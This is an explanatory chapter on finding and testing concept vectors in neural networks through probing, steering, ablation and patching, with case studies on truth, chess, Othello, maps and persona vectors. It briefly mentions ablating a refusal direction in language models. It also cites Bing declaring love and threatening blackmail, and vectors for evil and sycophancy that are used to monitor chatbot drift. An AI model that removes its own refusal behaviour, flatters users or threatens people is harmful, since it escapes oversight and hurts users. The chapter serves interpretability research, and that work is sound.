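### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a multiple of a vector *v* to an activation *a*:

*a* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the activation the other way. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the vector. If *v* has length 1, this leaves

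*a* − (*a* · *v*)*v*

which is the formula that amnesic probing uses to delete a property. A third intervention, patching, gives the activation the projection that another input's activation *b* has:

*a* + (*b* · *v* − *a* · *v*)*v*

Take the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) again, and suppose the other input has a projection of 5.

| Intervention | New activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
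| None | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Steering, α = 1 | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 |
| Steering, α = −1 | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Patching | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |

Steering moves every activation along the vector by the same amount, while ablation moves each one by whatever amount brings its projection onto the vector to zero.

The length of the vector matters for steering but not for ablation, since ablation starts by scaling the vector to length 1. In a study of how language models refuse requests, Arditi and colleagues added a vector at its full length in one test and removed its direction in another. Both interventions worked, and they reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, accept the calculations but argue that the first result concerns a step of a certain size, while the second concerns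 only the line along which the vector lies.

A probe's weights describe how to read a concept from a network's activations, but that doesn't make them a sensible vector to add to those activations. The weights have the same length as a difference of means, but they change in the opposite way when a unit is rescaled. If a unit's activations double, its entry in the difference of means also doubles, while its probe weight must halve to keep the probe's output the same.

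### What an intervention adds, and the controls it needs

An intervention can show whether the later layers use the property a probe detects, which the probe alone can't. In the earlier example where the class score is 4 times the first unit minus 3 times the second, the score is 5 at every activation in the table above, so changing the activation along (0.6, 0.8) doesn't affect it.

If the output changes, the later layers respond to the change in the activation. A researcher needs controls to attribute that response to the concept.

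One control is to add random vectors of the same length, because any large change to the activations might disturb the network. This control is easy to pass because, in a layer with 4,096 units, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, to any particular direction that matters. Comparing against a vector fitted to a different but related concept is a much harder test.

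Another test is to try several values of the strength α. If the vector represents the concept, the effect should grow with α and reverse when α is negative, at least over a moderate range. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and summarises the effect as the slope of a line fitted to the results.

The researcher also has to check what else changed. According to the studies that Braun reviews, large steering strengths make a language model's text worse, while strengths of 1 and −1 lower its score on a test of general knowledge by a couple of percentage points. Large steps may take activations outside the range the later layers received in training, and an entangled vector changes other concepts along with its own. One method tries to limit such side effects by predicting which SAE entries a steering vector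 will activate, then building a vector that activates the intended entry and as few others as possible.

### Moving false statements towards "true"

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used probes and interventions to look for a direction in Llama 2 language models that represents whether a statement is true. They wrote simple statements whose truth or falsity the models had very likely learned. Some were about which country a city is in, some translated Spanish words, and some compared two numbers. Other sets negated these statements with "not" or joined two of them with "and" or "or".

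To find where the models store this information, they first patched whole activations. They gave Llama 2 13B two labelled examples followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and asked whether the statement was true. Then they replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same prompt about Toronto. Three groups of activations affected the answer: those at the city's name, those at the statement's last word and full stop, and those at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. The team looked for a representation of truth in the second group.

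They compared three kinds of vector: the weights of a logistic regression, the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, and the direction from contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS looks for a direction that separates statements from their opposites, without using labels for which statements are true.

A vector could also detect probable text instead of truth. For the statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that Llama 2 70B gave the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives "France" a high probability even after "The city of Paris is not in". As a control, the team fitted vectors to nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. Probes based on these vectors did worse than chance on some of the sets where true statements were improbable.

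The team took vectors fitted to one kind of statement and used them on the Spanish translations. They added the vector to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones, then measured the effect on the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Suppose this difference averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and adding the vector raises it to 0.42 for the false ones. The shift has covered (0.42 + 0.6)/(0.6 + 0.6) = 85% of the gap. In the table, the first number is the effect of making false statements look true, and the second is the effect of making true statements look false.

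| Statements used for fitting | Vector | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.61, 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31, 0.73 | 0.55, 0.96 |
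| "Larger" and "smaller" | Logistic regression | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.54, 1.02 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Difference of means | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | CCS | 0.08, 0.17 | 0.57, 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.18, 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.68, 0.27 |

The three kinds of vector classified the translations about equally well, but the difference of means usually had the largest effect. This fits the earlier evidence that pattern vectors follow a concept's direction more closely than filters do.

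But some of the advantage may come from the length of the step. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average activation for false statements would give the same output from that vector's own probe as the average activation for true statements. Under this scaling, the difference of means keeps its full length, while a step in any other direction is only as long as the part of the difference that lies along that direction. In the earlier two-unit case, where the concept moves activations by (1, 0) and the filter is (1, −0.8), the filter's step would be (0.61, −0.49), with a length of 0.78 rather than 1. Comparing steps of equal length would show how much of the advantage is due to direction.

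The control vector's large effect is also a reason for caution. In the 13B model, this difference of means between likely and unlikely text covered 70% of the gap for false statements, far more than the vector from the number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true translations are nearly always the probable ones (a correlation of 0.95). The best truth vectors still had larger effects than the control, but comparing them only with random vectors would have made the evidence look much stronger than it is.

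### How far a truth direction generalises

Earlier truth probes had often failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark found a likely reason by comparing the directions that separate true from false statements in different datasets. In Llama 2 13B, the direction for statements about cities and the direction for their negations were opposite in early layers, at right angles in later layers, and aligned in still later ones.

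They suggest that such sets involve two features, truth and something like close association. "Paris is in France" is true and links two closely associated places, while "Paris is not in France" is false but links the same places. Suppose truth lies along the first unit and association along the second, and each feature is 1 when present and −1 when absent. The difference between true and false statements is then (2, 2) for plain statements and (2, −2) for negated ones, which are at right angles. If association were three times as strong, the differences would be (2, 6) and (2, −6), with a cosine similarity of −0.8. If truth were three times as strong instead, they would be (6, 2) and (6, −2), with a similarity of 0.8. The change across layers would then mean that truth becomes stronger relative to association.

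The example also explains why it helps to fit a vector to statements and their negations together. The association parts cancel, leaving (2, 0).

Model size had a similar effect to depth. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13B model but aligned in the 70B model. In both models, probes fitted to these number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, so the direction carries over to a very different subject.

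But more accurate probes didn't always make better interventions. In the 13B model, a difference-of-means probe fitted only to "larger than" statements covered 71% of the gap when added to false translations. Adding the "smaller than" statements made the probe more accurate on the translations but cut this effect to 26%. The team had no explanation for the drop.

All of these statements are simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "easy to verify". Telling these apart would require statements that are true but widely disbelieved, or false but widely believed.

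### How reliable steering is

The truth results are averages, which can hide inputs that respond in the wrong direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) and Braun's longer thesis on the same experiments measured how often this happens. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour of an AI assistant. One set tests whether the model chooses 10 dollars now over 100 dollars in a week.

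For each set, they paired 250 questions once with the matching answer and once with the opposite answer, and recorded the activations in one layer of Llama 2 7B Chat. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. They then steered the model on 500 new questions and measured how much the logit difference (matching answer minus opposite answer) changed.

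Steering worked on average but moved about a third of the answers the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets. For the six most steerable sets, the average shift was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on the prompts used to make the vector. A shift of 2.12 multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about eight. For the six least steerable sets, about half of the answers moved the wrong way, and with some prompts the average shift was also in the wrong direction.

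Too few examples can't be the main cause, because for most sets a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to one from 500 pairs. Better prompts didn't help much either. The team made vectors with seven kinds of prompt, adding instructions or worked examples, and none was consistently best. Vectors from different prompts had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same sets. A successful steering vector therefore isn't necessarily the only direction for a behaviour, since a very different vector may work about as well.

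Two measurements of the training activations predicted which sets were steerable. The first was how closely the activation differences for individual questions agreed with the average difference. Suppose one set has the differences (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and another has (0.2, 0.98) and (0.2, −0.98). All four have a length of 1, and the averages are (0.8, 0) and (0.2, 0). The individual differences have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the average in the first set but only 0.2 in the second, so the second set's average describes its individual questions poorly.

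When the individual differences disagree, their average is also shorter. In the example, an individual difference is 1.25 times as long as the average in the first set and 5 times as long in the second. Braun found ratios of about 2 for the most steerable sets and more than 4 for the least steerable. Because every vector was applied at a strength of 1, those for the least steerable sets also changed the activations less. This could partly explain their weaker average effects, but not the answers that moved the wrong way.

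The second predictor was how well the vector separated the two kinds of activation. It is the distance between their average projections divided by a typical standard deviation:

*d′* = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

If the two groups' averages are 2 apart, *d′* is 4 when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 1 when both are 2. When *d′* is 1, the groups overlap heavily, so a step that suits one activation will be wrong for many others.

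Both predictors are useful because researchers can calculate them before steering. But the evidence for them is correlational and comes from 36 sets in one 2023 model, and the two predictors are correlated with each other. Braun concludes that steering fails when no single direction fits the behaviour. Some failures may also come from the test itself, because language models can favour particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". Tan and colleagues, whose study Braun reviews, found that this bias partly explained the unreliability. They also found that the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in a second model, and that the vectors had smaller effects when the prompts included new instructions.

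### An effect through an inactive pathway

Even a reliable effect can be misleading, because patching along a vector can produce the expected output through a part of the network that is normally inactive (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*).

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number *x*. Its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries *x* to the output.

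Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run where the input was 5.

| Patched direction | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last direction combines two units that have no effect when patched separately. The projections onto it are 0.71 and 3.54, so patching adds 2.83 times the vector, which adds 2 to each of the first two units. The difference between the two inputs comes from the first unit and reaches the output through the second. The second unit is zero on every real input, but a researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the network stores its number along this direction.

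Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in a real network, GPT-2. They used sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary". To do this, it uses information about which name came first, and earlier work had traced how that information travels through the network. One feed-forward layer (a part that processes each token separately) along that path seemed to contribute nothing significant.

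The team used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name the patch removed, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. If the patch removes more than 100% of the preference, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers switched |
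|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of the direction is the part that the layer's output weights map to zero. The feed-forward layer has 3,072 units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. If the direction works as it appears to, removing the disconnected part should make no difference. Removing it eliminated most of the effect in the feed-forward layer, but little of the effect in the residual stream, where the information does pass.

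### The published reply

DAS's developers replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They object to the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks spread information across units. Activations vary along many directions, and there is no reason to expect these to exclude directions that later weights ignore.

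Their main argument is that the test would also reject the third unit in the copying network, even though everyone agrees that this unit is the right answer. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5.

The result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Patching normally uses a vector of length 1, here (0, 0.89, 0.45), which gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but it removes the discrepancy. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test. This network has only one output, so patching along its output weights always replaces the whole output, and the example can't show whether the test works in a layer with 768 outputs.

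Their objections to the GPT-2 results are stronger. The patch switched only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They note that a patch can remove half of a preference without changing any answers, such as by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already answered that several parts of the network contribute to the same signal, so a consistent shift of almost half is large for one direction in one layer.

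Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect in tests of factual knowledge, where they trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may mean only "give the other answer", and that a fair test would use facts that were not used to train the direction.

Despite their disagreement, both teams conclude that the information in GPT-2 is in the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the learned direction switched 70% of the answers in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer.

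### What remains of the objection

Replacing the whole activation is a useful reference because it involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if you split an activation into parts at right angles, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In GPT-2's feed-forward layer, patching the whole activation has an effect of −8% and patching one part has an effect of 46.7%, so the rest must have an effect of about −55%.

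Patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. On one benchmark, the median DAS score is two to three times the score for patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to training that keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is weak evidence that a learned direction isolates a concept better.

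This check would miss the problem in the copying network, where intervening on the misleading direction and intervening on the whole activation both change the output from 1 to 5. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) attributes the broader problem to hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs but become active under an intervention. Some are harmless, but others undermine conclusions about how the network normally works.

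To find out when this happens, Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. A planted unit responds only if the activation goes further in some direction than it does on any test prompt, so the models' normal answers don't change. Switching the pathways off then shows which interventions depended on them.

Training led DAS to use the planted pathways. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of its successes came mainly through these pathways when they were present during training and produced unusual activity in individual units. Checking whether the patched activation was far from natural ones was misleading in this task, because successful interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to their nearest natural activation than other successful interventions were.

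A better check was to limit each later unit to its range on natural inputs with the same answer and see whether the effect survived. When Liu and Chen applied this check to unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on unusual activity in later units. In Qwen2.5 7B, about 30% of successes did so in one grammar task, but only when the researchers prevented DAS from using the directions that most likely held the real signal. These figures could be too low because the check can miss cases where every unit stays within its natural range but the combination is unusual.

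The evidence so far doesn't suggest that hidden pathways explain most successful patches. The objection still applies to using a successful patch alone as evidence of where a network stores a concept, especially when the direction was trained for its effect on the output. It is weaker for a difference of means. In the copying network, the difference between activations for inputs of 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4), with a zero in the second position because the second unit never varies. Adding a large enough multiple of this vector could still push later layers out of their normal range.

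### Correcting a network with a concept vector

If a vector represents something a network shouldn't rely on, researchers can also use it to retrain the network. Pahde and colleagues tested this on skin-cancer classifiers trained on their dataset in which some melanoma images have timestamps. They continued training with an extra penalty,

(∇*f*(*a*) · *v*)²

where *f* is the network's output as a function of the activation and *v* is the vector for "timestamp". This is the square of the directional derivative that TCAV uses, so the network pays for any sensitivity to small steps along the vector.

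Using the wrong vector can do harm in two ways. As the two-unit case showed, a filter can indicate sensitivity to a concept that the network does not use, and the network would then be penalized for using other information. A filter can also miss a network's reliance on the concept. In the two-unit case, a network with the gradient (0.8, 1) relies on the concept, but its derivative along the filter (1, −0.8) is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so it receives no penalty.

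The team then put timestamps on all the test images and measured accuracy.

| Network | No correction | SVM filter | Logistic filter | Pattern vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For VGG16, the pattern vector made a very large difference, and accuracy on images without timestamps fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. The other networks relied less on the timestamp before the correction and gained less from it. For them, the pattern vector was at most 0.05 better than the best filter in the table. The SVM filter made the vision transformer worse.

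With real band-aids instead of timestamps, the pattern vector raised VGG16's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.79, and the SVM filter raised it to 0.78. The other three networks improved by at most 0.01 with any of the vectors, because band-aids had hardly affected most of them. After the correction for timestamps, VGG16 was still 0.11 less accurate on images with a timestamp than on images without one.

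## What kinds of concepts have been found

Researchers have looked for vectors that represent concepts visible in pictures, such as zebra stripes, aprons and signs of retinal disease. They have also looked for vectors that represent chess strategy, the discs on a game board, the location of a city or the emotion of a character in a story. Their evidence comes from decoding (reading a concept with a probe), measuring the output's sensitivity to a concept, and intervening on the activations.

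### Chess concepts that people already had

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. It combines a search through possible continuations with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. If the network represents ideas from human chess theory, it can't have copied them from people.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used linear probes to look for chess concepts in the network. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program that scores features of a position such as mobility, threats and king safety. The team wrote 116 more, for features such as forks and pins. A program calculates each concept from the position, so the labels don't depend on anyone's choice of examples.

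The team trained a probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 main layers and at many points in training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. For concepts with a numerical value, they measured accuracy with *r*², the share of the variation that the probe predicts. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

Many concepts started to become readable around step 32,000 of the million training steps. Stockfish's overall score for a position was hard to read before step 16,000, but from step 64,000 a probe on the tenth layer predicted it with an *r*² above 0.75. An opponent's threat to checkmate on the next move became easier to read from layer to layer, which suggests that the network itself computes at least one move ahead, without relying on the search. A second training run gave similar results.

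The probes' accuracy for two other concepts, threats and the difference in piece counts, peaked in an early layer of the trained network and then dropped sharply, so someone who probed only the last layer would miss them. The network may use these concepts to calculate something else and then discard them, or later layers may store them non-linearly.

Among the positions where a probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's score, 12 predictions were too favourable to White, and in all 12 positions White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can leave out such a capture because the program's search will examine it anyway, but accounting for it is more useful in AlphaZero's network. The errors therefore seem to reflect a real difference between the two programs.

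All of this evidence comes from decoding. McGrath and colleagues also used the human concepts to predict the network's estimate of who is winning. Early in training the count of pieces mattered most, and king safety and mobility became important later. This shows only that the concepts correlate with the output. The probes may detect something that merely accompanies each concept, and the team accepts that they can't rule this out. They also explain that it is difficult to intervene on one concept alone, because changing it can change another. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

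### Chess concepts that were new to people

Probing for known concepts can't reveal what AlphaZero knows that people don't. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for such concepts in four steps:

1. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Concepts found there are likely to be ones that AlphaZero learned late.
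2. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines that its search had considered. They then looked for a vector with few non-zero entries onto which the activations from the chosen line projected further at every move. (If the plan was to prevent something, they reversed the comparison.)
3. They tested whether a weaker version of the network could learn the concept from example positions and apply it to new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
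4. They kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games could rebuild its vector better than activations from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

As a control for the third step, networks were also trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and they improved much less on the concept's positions than networks trained on examples of the concept.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the concepts. One was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the other three between 2700 and 2800. Each player first solved 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally solved as many new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

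| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, but the fourth player's gain was a single puzzle. The team used random AlphaZero positions as a control for the networks but not for the grandmasters, so the players may have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of particular concepts. The new puzzles may also have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could vary.

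One of the more successful concepts involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster instead moved the bishop straight to the retreat square. This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards. Another concept, which put space ahead of material, seems to have been harder to learn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of its early puzzles but missed it in a later one.

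It is also hard to establish that a concept is new. The fourth step shows that a vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but it does not rule out that some player has already had the idea. Schut and colleagues point out that people already use bishop moves to provoke pawn weaknesses, and suggest that the queen sacrifice that follows may be new.

The team tested interventions on known strategic themes. Strengthening a theme's vector in the network's activations could improve the network's performance on puzzles about that theme, and the more accurate vectors helped most. This supports the method for finding vectors. For the new concepts, the evidence is instead that other networks, and perhaps people, could learn from the examples the vectors selected.

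### The board in an Othello network

Othello is a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Another version, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain this accuracy.

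The team then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares in every layer, while a probe with a hidden layer was wrong on as few as 1.7%. The probe with a hidden layer was wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained network, so its flexibility alone didn't explain its low error on the trained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a non-linear way.

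Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the low accuracy of linear probes to the labels. A linear probe trained to classify each board square as black, white or empty reached 75.0% accuracy, while one trained to classify it as holding the current player's disc, the opponent's disc or no disc reached 99.6%.

To see why the recoding matters, suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is.

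| Disc | Player to move | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | (1, 1) |
| Black | White | (−1, −1) |
| White | White | (1, −1) |
| White | Black | (−1, 1) |

The first unit alone separates "mine" from "yours". But the average activation is (0, 0) for both black and white discs, so the difference of means is zero, and no linear classifier gets all four cases right. The colour depends on the product of the two units, which a probe with a hidden layer can learn. The activations therefore contain the information about colour, but a linear probe can recover only whether a disc is "mine" or "yours", not whether it is black or white.

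The terms "mine" and "yours" suit Othello because a network that uses them needs only one rule for legal moves. A move is legal if it traps the other player's discs between two of one's own, whichever colour one is playing. Othello-GPT learned this coding through training, whereas AlphaZero's designers built it into the input, which always presents the board from the side of the player about to move.

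Both teams also edited the network's activations to represent a different board, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on that board. They counted each missing legal move and each predicted illegal move as an error. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until their probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. The network then made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even on boards that no legal game could reach, where it reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

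Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding their probe's vector to the activations. Changing a disc's owner left 0.10 errors and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without the change. The probe's weights worked as a vector to add in this case, though Yao and colleagues warn that this isn't always so.

These interventions provide some of the strongest evidence for any concept vector. The altered board predicts an exact list of moves, which a general disturbance would be very unlikely to produce. The vectors also came from probes trained to read the board, so, unlike in distributed alignment search, training didn't select them for their effect on the output.

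Li and colleagues also changed each disc in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's preferred move fell. In the network trained on random legal games, the discs that made the move legal mattered most. In a version trained on championship games, many other discs mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

The network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the network often settled on the right legal moves before the layer where they could read the whole board correctly. It may use shortcuts when few squares are empty. Changing the represented board still had the expected effect late in the game, with 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the board representation and shortcuts.

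Othello may also be a special case. Its legal moves depend entirely on the board and on whose turn it is, so keeping track of both greatly helps a network predict them. In ordinary text, the next word rarely depends so completely on one hidden state. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and also found evidence that they learn the board, but these models were still trained on lists of Othello moves.

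### Place and time in language models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether models trained on ordinary text have something like a map. They ran news headlines and the names of places, people and works through Llama 2 models. They then trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the activation at the end of each name or headline. The table gives the share of variation that the probes predicted for names and headlines outside their training data.

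| Names | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Probes with a hidden layer did little better, so whatever the models encode about place and time is mostly readable along directions.

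Gurnee and Tegmark raised the main objection themselves. The model might have a separate feature for each country and no map at all. A probe could then learn each country's average coordinates from its training labels and place every city at the centre of its country, so the map would be in the probe rather than the model.

They tested this by leaving out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They considered this weak evidence for a map, since the model could still have features for larger regions.

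Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, showed how much the objection matters. Predicting the average coordinates of a place's country accounts for 96–97% of the variation, so a probe can score high almost entirely by sorting places into countries. Within countries, the probe for Llama 2 7B ordered places poorly, with a correlation of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the training data, every probe did worse than always predicting the average. Leaving out a single country is an easier test, because its neighbours remain in the training data.

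Barenholtz also tried the same probes on static word vectors, which summarise the words that appear near each word in a large body of text. A word has the same vector in every sentence, so no network processes the name. One version averaged the vectors for the words in a name. Another used vectors for Wikipedia articles, which already identify the right place or person.

| Source of the vectors | Variation predicted (latitude, longitude) | Median error | Variation predicted (year of death) | Median error |
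|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

One mundane clue to a place's longitude is that the names of places further east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those further west are closer to the names of American universities. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a more general explanation, that how often two places or dates appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are. This would produce map-like and timeline-like arrangements in both word vectors and large language models.

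So probing accuracy does not show that a language model has learned more than word associations. Word associations can still produce a map, though, and Llama 2's is much more precise than those in static word embeddings. It also contains some detail within countries. After Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that linearly predicted the country, a new probe still ordered places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53.

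The evidence that the model uses this information, which comes from interventions, is weaker. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual units in Llama 2 7B that follow place or time. Fixing one time unit at different values could change the decade the model predicted for when a famous song, film and book were written. Setting one place unit to zero did the most harm to predictions about climate, and when another was set to zero, the predictions harmed most often involved the word "Europe". These tests show that a few units affect predictions where place or time is plausibly relevant, but not that the model uses an internal map.

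A better test would use positions that depend on the particular text, because a fixed vector for each word can't contain those. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) come closer to this test with probes and interventions on a synthetic dataset of object positions. They conclude that language models represent physical space linearly.

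### Character traits

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) looked for directions behind traits such as evil, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and a tendency to make things up. As an example of a chatbot changing character in alarming ways, it cites Microsoft's Bing, which declared love for users and threatened blackmail. As The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* explains, the researchers compared a model's activations with and without the trait, which is the same idea as a pattern vector.

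*Persona vectors* reports that projections onto the vectors can track changes in a model's character while people are using it (decoding), and that steering along the vectors can control those changes (intervention). The researchers also used the vectors to identify training data likely to make a model worse, and intervened during training to stop the model from picking up a bad trait.

Researchers from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes later mapped the activations for many characters in several open-weight models. Anthropic reports that one direction in this space, the "Assistant Axis", is closely associated with helpful, professional characters. It could help detect when a chatbot is drifting from its usual role.

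The evidence doesn't fully support the names given to these vectors. A vector for "evil" separates the responses that researchers counted as evil from those they didn't, and steering along it produces more responses of that kind. But the vector may represent villainous characters in fiction, hostile language or a willingness to do harm. These would often have the same effect on a conversation, but their effects could differ in new situations.

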